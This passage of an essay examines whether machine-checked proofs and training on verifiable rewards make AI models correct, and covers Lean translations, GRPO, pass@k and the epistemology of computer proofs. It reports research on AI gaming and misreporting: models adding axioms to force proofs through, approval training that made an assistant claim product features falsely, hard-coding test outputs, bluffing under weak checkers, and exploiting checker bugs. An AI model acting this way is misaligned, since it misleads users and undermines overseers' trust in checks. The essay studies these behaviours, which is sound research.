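A rough calculation shows why both versions work. We can write $F$ as a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers $k = (k_1, k_2)$, where larger pairs mean faster oscillation. If $F$ has $s$ bounded derivatives, the wave for $k$ has a size of at most about $|k|^{-s}$. Solving for $N^{-1}F$ can multiply that size by about $|k|$, and taking $m$ derivatives multiplies it by about $|k|^m$. The wave therefore contributes at most about

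$$|k|^{\,m+1-s}$$

to the total. With $s = m+4$ this is $|k|^{-3}$, and with $s = m+5$ it is $|k|^{-4}$. In two dimensions, the sum over all pairs is finite whenever the exponent is below −2, so four extra derivatives are enough and five are more than enough. The Lean proof uses five because it relies on a general lemma that is set up for the fourth power.

The paper's stronger bound appears to be correct, but the Lean code doesn't confirm it. The difference also seems harmless for the main theorem. $F$ is smooth, so it has derivatives of every order, including the fifth. Lean accepted the main theorem, so the bounds its proof uses must have been strong enough.

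Their other example comes from the paper's proof that two solutions must be the same. The paper bounds a quantity involving the pressure by citing a known theorem from harmonic analysis. The Lean proof uses an easier theorem instead and reaches a different bound, which can't be converted into the paper's. In one respect the Lean proof proves more, because its bound holds at every moment, not just almost every moment. But if the paper had misapplied the theorem it cites, checking the Lean proof wouldn't have revealed the mistake.

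Bastounis and colleagues concede that the Lean code shows that "the theorem is correct", and they do not claim that the paper's proof is wrong. They object that people may treat the code as a check on the written proof, which they think should go through ordinary peer review. They seem right, but they go a little too far in suggesting that the code may be no reason for confidence in the written argument, because a lemma that holds with five derivatives is some evidence for a similar lemma with four.

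### Is faithful translation harder than the halting problem?

They also argue that no AI could ever translate all mathematics faithfully. Imagine a textbook that gives a polynomial $p$ with whole-number coefficients. It defines $n$ as the smallest natural number for which

$$p(n, x_1, \dots, x_k) = 0$$

has no solution in natural numbers $x_1, \dots, x_k$. It then defines $r = 1/(n+1)$ and remarks that $(r+1)^2 = r^2 + 2r + 1$. That looks trivial, since it holds for every number. But if the equation has a solution for every $n$, the smallest $n$ without one doesn't exist, and neither does $r$. In that case, according to Bastounis and colleagues, the remark has no faithful translation, and the AI should decline to give one. So it has to find out whether $n$ exists.

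No program can do this for every polynomial. For any computer program, there is a polynomial of this kind whose equation has a solution for exactly those $n$ on which the program stops. So the textbook's $n$ exists exactly when there is an input on which the program runs forever. Even a device that solved the halting problem couldn't always determine whether there is such an input. It could test 0, 1, 2 and so on until it found one, but if there were none, it would keep testing and never reach an answer. This explains only why the obvious method fails, but the paper proves that every other method fails too. Bastounis and colleagues construct harder and harder versions, without limit, by making the definition of $n$ more complicated. They summarise this by calling faithful translation "harder than any computational problem".

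They also show what can go wrong if an AI tries translations until Lean accepts one. Take the polynomial $x_1 + x_2 - n$. Setting $x_1 = n$ and $x_2 = 0$ always makes it zero, so the textbook's $n$ doesn't exist. But Lean has a function that returns the smallest number in a set, and for an empty set it returns 0. A translation that uses this function gives $n = 0$ and $r = 1$, even though the original definition describes nothing, and Lean confirms that $(1+1)^2 = 1 + 2 + 1$. Defaults like this are common in Lean (dividing by zero gives zero, for example), so this is a practical danger even in much simpler texts.

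The theorem about polynomials is correct, but it doesn't show that translation is hard. We can translate a sentence without knowing whether the thing it describes exists. For example, we can translate "The present King of France is bald" into German although France has no king. In 1905 Bertrand Russell analysed that sentence as saying that there is exactly one present King of France and that he is bald. We can read the textbook the same way, as saying that there is a smallest $n$ for which the equation has no solution, and that if $r = 1/(n+1)$, then $(r+1)^2 = r^2 + 2r + 1$. A very simple program could write this formal statement for any polynomial, although no program can decide for every polynomial whether the statement is true. If there is no such $n$, the statement is false and nobody can prove it, which is the right result because the textbook made a mistake.

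Bastounis and colleagues could reply that they require a translation of the whole text, including proofs that Lean accepts. An AI would then have to prove that $n$ exists before it could finish. But the difficulty would be finding a proof that the textbook left out, and we already knew that no program can find or rule out a proof in every case.

Their result also assumes an AI that always answers, either with a faithful translation or by saying that none exists. The result doesn't apply to an AI that can also answer "I can't tell", and Bastounis and colleagues conclude that a trustworthy translator would often have to admit that it doesn't know. A comment on the forum post *Assurance Requires Formal Proofs, Which Are Provably Impossible* makes the same point about computer security. The halting problem rules out an analyser that correctly sorts every program into "secure" and "insecure",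 but not one that can also label a program "uncertain".

The result also concerns the worst case among infinitely many texts, most of which nobody would write, so it doesn't show how often an AI would mistranslate an ordinary textbook. A human translator would do no better with these polynomials, since nobody has a general method for deciding whether $n$ exists. Nobody seems to have published a reply to the paper yet.

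### How often translations fail

Experience with real texts gives better reasons to worry. In spring 2026, Meta announced that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 checked definitions and theorems. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who looked at the results. Meta claimed to have translated 56% of the target statements in one of the books, but Jack McCarthy couldn't find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent looked at the book on algebraic geometry and found that the AI had proved the parts that Mathlib already contained and failed on the rest. Meta had relied mostly on other AI models to check whether the translations were faithful.

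These are readers' verdicts on two of the books. A more systematic test gave eight AI systems 227 university-level statements to translate into Lean. In the system with the widest gap between compiling and being faithful, 87.2% of the statements had translations that compiled, but two AI judges from different companies both judged the translation faithful for only 57.7%. People reviewed the rejected translations and confirmed errors in 23.8% of all the statements. So at least 27% of the translations that compiled had a different meaning from the original.

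### Rules, contracts and quantities

*The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) draws attention to how easily OpenAI could supply a formal proof alongside the ordinary one, when until very recently such proofs took enormous amounts of tedious work. If they are becoming easy to produce, it may be worth checking everyday questions this way, such as whether a security policy has a gap or who is liable under a contract.

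When an AI writes "prime" in Lean, it normally uses a definition from Mathlib that experts have already checked. No such library exists for reasoning problems in everyday language, and *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) points out that the model makes up all the axioms for them itself. The paper calls it "formalization gaming" when a model exploits this freedom to get a proof accepted.

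Suppose a company gives employees who work on a Sunday a day off, and Ana worked on Sunday. It doesn't follow that Ana gets a day off, because she might be a contractor. But a model can complete the proof by adding an axiom that Ana is an employee, and Lean will accept it. In mathematics, a reader could spot the addition in the list of axioms, because anything beyond Lean's three standard ones is suspicious. In this example, the problem's premises are also extra axioms, so the reader would have to compare every extra axiom with the original text.

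Plain numbers in Lean have no units, so a formal proof of the paracetamol calculation wouldn't reveal a weight entered in pounds either. A formal statement can include units, but then someone has to get them from the text correctly. Physics also has its own notation, for example for quantum states. In *FormalScience*, Meadows, Zhang and Freitas (2026) found this enough of an obstacle for current AI that they built a translation system that keeps a person involved.

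*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett) proposes a test for legal rules that doesn't need a correct translation for comparison. A model translates a rule into logic, then back into English, then into logic again. A program checks whether the two logical versions are equivalent. If they aren't, the method tries to find the step that went wrong and repair it. The researchers tried this on the Texas transportation code and the Texas parks and wildlife code.

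When the two logical versions disagree, something has certainly gone wrong, but agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. Suppose an airline has the rule "Passengers may bring two bags weighing up to 10 kg", meaning 10 kg in total. A model might translate this into logic as 10 kg for each bag. Translated back, the rule becomes "Passengers may bring two bags, each weighing up to 10 kg", which is unambiguous. The second logical version will then match the first and repeat its mistake.

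A perfect logical structure can also leave the meaning of a word open. In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked whether a rule that forbids vehicles in a park covers bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. A logician might write the rule as "if $x$ is a vehicle, $x$ may not be in the park." A program can apply that correctly once someone has specified which things are vehicles.

### Human usage decides the match

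A sentence gets its meaning from how people use its words, so that usage also determines whether a formal statement matches the sentence. If English speakers don't count a toy car as a vehicle, a formal rule that bans toy cars mistranslates a ban on vehicles. The match therefore depends on human usage even when a computer has checked everything else.

Training on human writing helps with this task, because a model that has learned how people typically understand a phrase has usually learned what it means. In the test with 227 statements, the two AI judges agreed with most human reviewers on 91.5% of a random sample, and the judges' mistakes were mostly rejections of good translations. AI can also help find mismatches in very long code. When Bastounis and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra which lemma in the Navier–Stokes paper they suspected, it reported in under four minutes that the paper uses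 four derivatives and the Lean code uses five.

But the typical reading can be wrong. An author may start the natural numbers at 1 when most writers in the field start at 0, or a contract may define "day" as a working day. A model that always uses the typical reading will get these wrong, and a second model trained on much the same text may approve the mistake. Meta's textbooks failed despite checks by other models, which is consistent with this worry, though the models may just not have been very good.

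A person who can't read Lean or logic can still help by judging particular cases. One could ask the airline whether a passenger with two 9 kg bags may board, rather than whether the formula is correct, and compare the answer with the result of running the formal rule. A formula that allows 10 kg per bag would let the passenger board, but the airline would refuse because it meant 10 kg in total.

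## Whether training on computed verdicts makes a model correct

Developers can use computed checks to train a model as well as to test its answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts a problem several times, a program grades each attempt, and training raises the probability of the attempts that passed.

### How the training works

Suppose the question is "What is the smallest prime factor of 2,147,483,649?" The model generates eight answers at a temperature above 0, so they can differ. A program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it ends with 3 and 0 otherwise. Say two of the eight pass. A widely used version of the method, called GRPO, then subtracts the group's average reward $\bar r$ from each answer's reward $r_i$:

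$$A_i = r_i - \bar r$$

The average reward is 0.25, so the two passing answers score 0.75 and the other six score −0.25. (The standard version also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.) Training adjusts the network's parameters to make the tokens in answers with positive scores more probable and the tokens in answers with negative scores less probable. The updated model then generates new answers, and the process repeats.

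For a single question, the average reward is the probability that the model's answer passes:

$$J = \sum_y \pi(y)\,V(y)$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the model's probability for the answer $y$, and $V(y)$ is 1 if the program accepts $y$ and 0 if it doesn't. $J$ is highest when the model puts all its probability on answers that pass. A base model does best by giving a common mistake a probability equal to its frequency in human writing, but here the mistake gets a reward of 0, however many people make it.

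Human writing still determines where training starts. If all eight answers fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

A computed verdict can depend on people too. In mathematics, the program usually compares the model's answer with a stored one, which may be wrong. If the stored answers had come from a 1955 biology textbook, training would have rewarded the model for answering that humans have 48 chromosomes, when they have 46.

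A reward for the final answer also doesn't depend on how the model got there. The model may have added up the digits of 2,147,483,649 to find the factor 3, or guessed 3 because small factors are common. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) describes a test that cuts the written reasoning short at various points and measures how much the model's answer changes. The paper concludes that rewarding final answers doesn't ensure that the reasoning influences the answer or that a reader could verify the reasoning.

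Training on computed verdicts rewards "I don't know" no more than a wrong answer, so it encourages guessing, as most benchmarks do. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites studies in which reinforcement learning made models less likely to abstain, even on questions that have no answer. It also reports conflicting findings on whether models that have gone through all the usual training stages hallucinate more.

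### Reward from human approval

The main alternative to computed verdicts is to reward answers that people like. People compare pairs of answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and its prediction serves as the reward. This works for questions that no program can grade, but people may prefer a false answer that they welcome and can't check.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied this in a simulated shop. An AI assistant saw a table of each product's features, while the customer saw only the prices. The customer wanted a certain feature, and the table showed that the cheapest product had it, showed that it didn't, or left the entry blank. The researchers compared a small Llama model before and after training for immediate user satisfaction. This table shows how often it claimed that the cheapest product had the feature:

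| What the assistant saw | Before approval training | After approval training |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Entry left blank | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The researchers used Cramér's V to measure the association between what the model had seen and what it claimed. This statistic is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if either determines the other. It fell from 0.575 to 0.269, while the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%.

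The researchers also asked the model multiple-choice questions about the products and treated its probabilities as its beliefs. These probabilities had changed less than its claims, so Liang and colleagues think the model had become "uncommitted to reporting" the truth more than confused about it. That is closer to Frankfurt's idea of bullshit than anything a base model does. But multiple-choice probabilities are a rough measure of belief, since the same training can change them too.

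The models were small and are now old, and a developer who rewarded satisfaction measured after the product had arrived might have got a different result. Reinforcement learning itself wasn't at fault, because the same algorithm would have pushed the model towards the truth if a program had compared each claim with the table and rewarded only accurate ones.

### New ability, or rare answers made common

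Models trained on verifiable rewards solve many more problems on the first attempt. They may have learned to solve problems that they couldn't solve before, or training may only have made correct answers common that used to be rare. To tell these apart, researchers give the untrained model many attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, known as pass@k, is

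$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If a model's chance of solving a problem on each attempt is $p = 0.02$, its first attempt succeeds only 2% of the time, but at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds with probability $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or about 87%. If training raises $p$ to 0.6, first-attempt accuracy rises thirtyfold on a problem the model could already solve.

The dispute began with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which made this comparison in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with only a few attempts at each problem, but their base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. In another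 experiment, training raised first-attempt accuracy from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share of problems the model could solve in 256 attempts.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found much the same with a newer model, Qwen3-4B, on 120 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
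| 1 | 10.26% | 19.77% |
| 16 | 31.02% | 39.41% |
| 64 | 43.29% | 51.85% |
| 128 | 52.50% | 57.10% |
| 256 | 61.64% | 61.40% |

They also ran the two models side by side. The base model generated the text, but wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed, the program used the trained model's token. This happened at only about 4% of positions, but it recovered 90.5% of the gain in first-attempt accuracy. Only making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, recovered 35% of the gain. Inserting "Wait", which the trained model used especially often, by a fixed rule lowered accuracy from 10% to about 4.5%, so it matters where such words occur.

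The possibility of lucky guesses weakens the evidence from the equal scores at 256 attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one with a probability of $1 - 0.999^{256}$, or about 23%. The base model's answers were also more varied than the trained model's, so it probably benefited more from luck. Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the models could still solve in a set of school mathematics. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. The researchers also got similar results on programming tasks, where an answer is very unlikely to pass every test by luck.

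Training on factual questions also seems to make models more often give correct answers that they previously gave only rarely. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, rewarded models for correct answers given without any written reasoning, then tested them on other facts. Accuracy rose by an average of about 27% relative to its starting level. For one Llama model, it rose from 30% to 46% on questions that people had typed into Google. The untrained models could usually produce the same answers when given 256 attempts. Training made no real difference on SimpleQA, a set of questions so hard that the models started at around 4% or 5% accuracy.

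This is the expected result if the facts came from the training text and the reward only made the model more likely to state them. The gain still matters for correctness, because someone who asks when a treaty was signed usually sees one answer and can't tell which of 256 is right. Repeated attempts are much more useful in mathematics, where a proof checker can pick out the one that works.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, have the strongest evidence for new ability. They trained a small network from scratch on an artificial language, so they knew all its training data. The language has rules for replacing strings of letters with single letters, and the task was to reduce a long string to one letter within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, applying the rules one at a time exceeds that limit. The training reward depended only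 on the format and the final letter.

Before this training, the network solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each. All 32,768 attempts failed, so its average chance of success per attempt was very probably below 1 in 10,000. After training, it could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine rules. For example, if one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", it could turn "bae" into "a" in a single step.

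They repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, training it to simplify logical circuits. The untrained model rarely solved a circuit that needed shortcuts, even in 1,024 attempts. After training, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 circuits at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts each. Every success used at least one valid shortcut. The model also used one shortcut correctly on 7 of 9 circuits, although no example had shown it and no training problem had required it.

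The limit on space makes this result less dramatic, because the model could already apply single steps before this training and, with more room, might have solved some of the same problems the long way. Still, the shortcuts were valid and new to the network, so the training did more than make existing complete solutions more common. When Abdulsalam and colleagues changed the earlier training so that the network rarely saw several reductions in a row, it never reliably learned the shortcuts, so the new ability depended on what the network had already learned.

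*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly argues that training on solvable steps can make longer problems solvable. Suppose a solution needs 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will get them all right with probability $0.5^{20}$, about one in a million, and the chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts is only about 0.1%. If training on shorter problems raises the reliability of each step to 95%, the chance of solving the whole problem on the first attempt becomes $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. The model can now solve a problem it almost never solved before, without having learned any new kind of step.

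So the two sides are partly describing the same process at different scales. They still disagree about how often ordinary training builds up ability in this way. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that it often doesn't because the model fails every attempt at the problems that most need a new approach, so it gets no reward to learn from. The paper's remedy is a curriculum that orders the training problems so that easier ones prepare the model for harder ones.

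*The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) reports that models fail to learn some problems even when some of their attempts are correct and rewarded. Longer training may help in other cases. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), most of the early gain came from better formatting, but 2,000 further steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%.

These experiments used small models, and they don't set a ceiling for current systems, which have proved theorems that nobody had proved before.

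### When a proof checker supplies the reward

AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, learned from Lean's verdicts on its proofs. It started from a language model trained on human writing, including code and mathematics. Another model translated about a million problems written in ordinary language into many millions of formal statements, and AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them. When Lean accepted a proof, training made AlphaProof more likely to produce the steps in it.

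People translated the six problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved three, and a second DeepMind system solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score, although they took up to three days on some problems and contestants get nine hours in total. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof kept training during the competition on variations it had generated.

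Lean's verdict is a better reward than a comparison with a stored answer. Lean checks every step of the argument, so a lucky guess at the result earns no reward. It can also check proofs of statements that nobody has proved before. AlphaProof can even learn from proving mistranslated problems, such as when the translator turns "There are infinitely many odd numbers" into a statement about primes.

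AlphaProof's success doesn't show that the method would work as well outside mathematics. Kruer (2026), in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*, calls pure mathematics the "absolute best case scenario", because a theorem's statement already specifies exactly what a solution must achieve. Most work has no such specification, and writing one can take more effort than doing the work.

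The checker also has to resist exploitation by the system being trained. In a May talk, *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, de Moura (2026) warned that reinforcement learning agents "will exploit every shortcut". If a system in training found a kernel bug like the one behind the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, it would earn a full reward for each false theorem the bug let through.

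In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver, who led the work on AlphaProof's predecessor AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, use AlphaProof to support the much broader claim that a system imitating people can't go far beyond what they know and inherits their mistakes. They argue that a system trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits. To make discoveries that aren't in the written record, a system has to act, observe what happens and learn from the results. It would then produce its own data, which would improve as the system did. By their account, AlphaProof started with about 100,000 proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more.

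Observation can correct a mistake that everyone has written down, as a new count of human chromosomes did in 1956. But AlphaProof gets feedback unusually quickly, because Lean can check millions of proofs a day, whereas a drug trial can take years. No future experiment is likely to settle some historical questions, such as whether Richard III had his nephews killed.

What a model learns from results also depends on which results are rewarded. Silver and Sutton want rewards to come from effects in the world instead of a person's advance judgement of an action. Customer satisfaction in the simulated shop is such an effect, and rewarding it produced false claims. They could answer that the reward should come only after the customer has used the product. That would probably remove much of the incentive to mislead, but only where the customer eventually finds out that a claim was false.

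### Claims that no program checks

Training on checked answers would be much more valuable if it also made a model more accurate on questions whose answers nobody can check. This is hard to measure, because testing accuracy requires knowing the right answers. Researchers therefore usually train a model on one subject and test it on another for which they have answers.

Yang and colleagues' results on factual questions are encouraging because the models improved on facts for which they had received no reward. The improvement also carried over from one set of questions to another, except where SimpleQA was involved. Yang and colleagues didn't test popular misconceptions separately, so their results don't show whether the training would stop a model from giving the arthritis answer.

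In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a base model with 4 billion parameters on 5,000 problems each. When the problems were mathematical and a program checked the answers, accuracy on a standard mathematics test rose from 71.6% to 79.8%. Accuracy on a programming test rose from 58.5% to 82.9%, although the training problems included almost no programming. But accuracy on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, stayed at 43.4%.

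Training on checked answers also improved the model's conversation, but far less than training with a reward model did. An AI judge preferred the model's replies to a reference model's in 4.3% of cases before training and 29.9% afterwards. When Yin and colleagues instead trained the model on ordinary chat requests with a reward model, the figure reached 61.2%. That version also scored 79.2% in mathematics, almost the same as the version trained on checked answers, so a reward based on preferences doesn't always make a model less accurate.

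The conversation scores measure which replies a judge prefers. The simulated shop showed that people can prefer false replies, so a model's score doesn't indicate whether it makes more or fewer false claims.

A model may also learn a skill properly but fail to apply it in another domain. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) describes models that solved artificial problems with the intended strategy but switched to a more fragile one when the problems came from a different domain. Training rewards wouldn't reveal this, because the model was using the intended strategy on the training problems.

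Researchers disagree about how far the progress of current systems extends beyond checkable tasks. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Staff at the testing organisation METR asked models to design new tests of AI and found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

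*"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* (Todd, 2026) objects that models can be worse at something and still improve at it. GPT-5.4 completed none of a set of realistic legal tasks in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November. Todd expects models to match human experts on a benchmark of arguments in philosophy and AI safety in the first half of 2028 if the trend continues. Todd also thinks verifiability is a matter of degree, so the same training works on harder-to-check tasks but takes longer.

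Todd is right that these abilities are improving, but the gap could still be growing if the checkable ones are improving faster. The trends also don't show that correctness is carrying over from checked tasks. Developers train their models on expert feedback and preferences too, which could account for much of the progress. And the philosophy benchmark scores a model by how closely its ratings match those of experts, so a model could get a perfect score by learning what experts typically think, including anything they all get wrong.

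### When the checker is flawed

Training on verdicts makes a model more likely to pass the check. If the check accepts some wrong answers, the model can learn to produce those instead of doing the task.

Suppose a model has to write a program that sorts lists, and the checker runs it on ten fixed lists. Genuine attempts pass 10% of the time. One attempt in a thousand ignores the task and stores the ten expected outputs, which always passes. If each round of training makes an approach more common in proportion to how often it passes, the ratio of stored-output attempts to genuine ones grows tenfold per round. After three rounds the two are equally common, and after four about 91% of attempts use stored outputs. The reward rises throughout, but the model gets worse at writing programs that sort. Changing the lists every time would prevent this particular shortcut.

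Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, worked out when this kind of failure occurs. Their models had to judge whether Python functions were correct. If a model answered "buggy", it had to give an input on which the function fails, and it earned a reward $r$ if a program confirmed the failure. If it answered "correct", it earned $b$ without any check, because tests generally can't show that a function is right. A model that falsely called a buggy function "correct" therefore always earned $b$.

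If a genuine attempt to find a failing input succeeds with probability $p$, and success has reward $r$, the average reward for trying is $pr$. Bluffing earns more when its reward, $b$, is greater than $pr$. One of the paper's models started with $p = 0.735$, so with both rewards set to 1 it would have averaged 0.735 for trying and 1 for bluffing. The paper tested the rule on code, logic puzzles and school mathematics, where the bluff was to answer "I don't know". When $pr/b$ started above 1, no run ended with the model mostly bluffing. But a very high reward for finding bugs led models to reject correct functions, and at $pr/b = 3$ two models accepted only 45% and 52% of the correct ones.

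With a working check, training can also recover from a start in which bluffing earns slightly more reward, because genuine attempts improve with practice. Bottman and Oblomkov showed this by comparing the check with a lottery that rewarded genuine attempts at random, with the same average reward at the start. On logic puzzles with $pr/b = 0.95$, all four runs with the lottery ended in bluffing, while all four with the real check recovered, and the model ended up giving the honest verdict on 68% to 85% of the puzzles where bluffing was possible.

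In one set of these puzzles, a probe fitted before the training could still read the right answer from the model's activations after the model had started to bluff. The assistant in the simulated shop seemed to change similarly, since its claims shifted more than its multiple-choice answers did. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) also found that training on verifiable rewards changed a model's output much more than its internal representation of arithmetic errors. If this pattern holds more widely, a model trained with a flawed checker may often still have the information to answer correctly, and correcting the reward could be enough to restore the right answers.

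## Who knows that a machine-checked claim is true

Training can make a model right more often without giving anyone a good reason to trust a particular answer. Whether a person is entitled to believe an answer depends largely on how it was produced, and philosophers have proposed several conditions that this process must meet.

### Reliability, sensitivity and safety

According to Alvin Goldman's *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that mostly produces true beliefs. In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Robert Nozick argued that knowledge has to be sensitive, meaning that the person wouldn't believe the claim if it were false. Ernest Sosa and others proposed safety instead, which requires that the person couldn't easily have been wrong.

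Reliability alone isn't enough for knowledge. Near two billion, only about one whole number in 21 is prime, so a model that answers "not prime" for every number of that size is right about 95% of the time. It's right about 2,147,483,649, but it doesn't know that this number isn't prime, because it would have given the same answer for 2,147,483,647, which is prime.

Nozick designed sensitivity to exclude beliefs like this one. In symbols, the condition is

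$$\neg p \;\Box\!\!\rightarrow\; \neg B_M(p)$$

Here $B_M(p)$ means that someone believes $p$ by method $M$, and the arrow means "if the first were the case, the second would be". On the standard theory of such conditionals, we check whether the person still believes $p$ in the possible situations most like ours where $p$ is false. But there is no possible situation in which 2,147,483,649 is prime, so the conditional is trivially true. The model that always answers "not prime" therefore passes, and so would someone who picked that answer by tossing a coin.

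Nozick knew this, and for necessary truths he relied on another condition, that the person would still believe the claim in slightly different circumstances where it was still true. The coin-tosser fails this condition, but the model that always answers "not prime" passes this one too.

Safety has the same problem if we apply it only to the claim itself, because a belief in something that couldn't have been false can't be wrong. It becomes useful when we consider what else the same method could easily have produced, including its answers to similar questions. The coin could have landed the other way, and the question could have been about a number smaller by two, so both methods could easily have given a false answer.

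Euler's method also explains why some statements about impossible cases seem informative. "If 7 had divided 2,147,483,647, Euler would have noticed" sounds right, and "Euler would have missed it" sounds wrong, although the standard theory counts both as trivially true. The first sounds right because his method finds such a factor in any number that has one.

### Recall, a guess and a program

If a model recalls that 2,147,483,647 is prime, it is repeating what people have written, which is fairly safe for such a famous number. But the model may still easily give a different answer. If it gives "prime" a probability of 0.97, then at temperature 1 it will produce something else in about three runs in a hundred. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) mentions that a model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin and a reworded version with Hamburg. If the model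 could easily have been given the other wording, its right answer wasn't very safe.

A model's output looks the same whether it knows that 2,147,483,649 is not prime or guesses correctly. One way to detect a guess is to delete the part of the question that the answer should depend on, which here is the number. If the model still answers "not prime", the number can't have been the reason for its answer. Fierro and colleagues describe earlier research that used this kind of filter to remove facts a model had guessed.

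Running trial division is much safer than either, because the same program gives the right answer for 2,147,483,647, 2,147,483,649 and any other number within its range. But the method also includes writing the program and reporting its output, and a model can get those steps wrong. A reader who sees only "not prime" can't tell which of the three methods the model used, but if the answer includes the factors, the reader doesn't need to know.

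All of these conditions concern beliefs, so someone who denies that models have beliefs will also deny that they know anything. Fierro and colleagues suggest counting a claim as believed if the model is much more confident in it than in the alternatives. One of the stricter definitions they consider also requires the model to believe everything that follows from the claim. This is far too much to ask in mathematics, because anyone who knew the axioms of arithmetic would have to believe every theorem that follows from them, including ones nobody has found yet. They also give a looser definition, which requires only that the model probably gets the relevant consequences right. A model that knows 3 divides 2,147,483,649 should then also say that the number isn't prime. They surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers, and found that philosophers and computer scientists preferred different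 definitions and disagreed about when a model can be said to know something.

Readers can learn that a machine-checked claim is true without settling this question. A thermometer has no beliefs, but people learn the temperature from it because its readings are reliable and could not easily have been wrong.

A proof checker seems to be an even better instrument, but its reliability depends on how we describe the method of using it. In July 2026 a bug led two kernels to accept a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. Suppose that on the same day a mathematician had accepted an ordinary theorem from Lean's main library because the same two kernels had passed it. If the method is to believe whatever both kernels accept, it also leads to believing the false disproof. If the method is to believe what both kernels accept from ordinary Lean code by honest authors, the bug hardly affected its reliability,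 because ordinary code couldn't trigger the bug. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between such descriptions the generality problem.

### Whether a computer proof is empirical

Long before language models, philosophers argued about who knows that a machine-checked claim is true. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. They showed, in a step people could check by hand, that any smallest map that needed five colours would have to contain at least one of 1,834 arrangements of regions. A computer then showed that no such map can contain any of these arrangements, and no person could check that step.

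In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), Thomas Tymoczko objected that "no mathematician has seen a proof of the 4CT", the four-color theorem (quoted in Tanswell and Berg, *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*). Tymoczko thought a proof has to be surveyable, meaning that a person can take it in and verify it as a whole. The proof of the four-color theorem has a gap that a computer run fills, so anyone who believes the theorem relies on a premise that *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) states as "Carefully written computer programs reliably output true claims." That premise rests on experience with computers. Tymoczko concluded that we know the theorem, but only empirically, as we know results in physics.

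Thomas Tymoczko was right that computers make mistakes. Thomas Nicely discovered a division error in Intel's Pentium processor after getting wrong results from his own programs about primes. But as Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied in 1980, many traditional proofs depend on someone having calculated correctly, and our reasons for trusting that person also come from experience. If relying on a computer makes the four-colour theorem empirical, then much of the mathematics done before computers was empirical too.

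Tyler Burge gave a more ambitious reply in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998). He argued that a computer's output can give people a priori warrant, a reason for belief whose force doesn't come from experience. His argument builds on his view of memory. By the end of a long proof, a mathematician relies on remembering that the early steps were sound. Burge held that memory keeps the reasons for those steps available without becoming one of them. If it did become one, every long proof would be partly about the mathematician's brain. He thought testimony works similarly, so that a hearer can receive a priori warrant from a speaker who has it (Malmgren 2006). On this view, the hearer needs eyes or ears to get the message, but they don't supply the reason to believe it.

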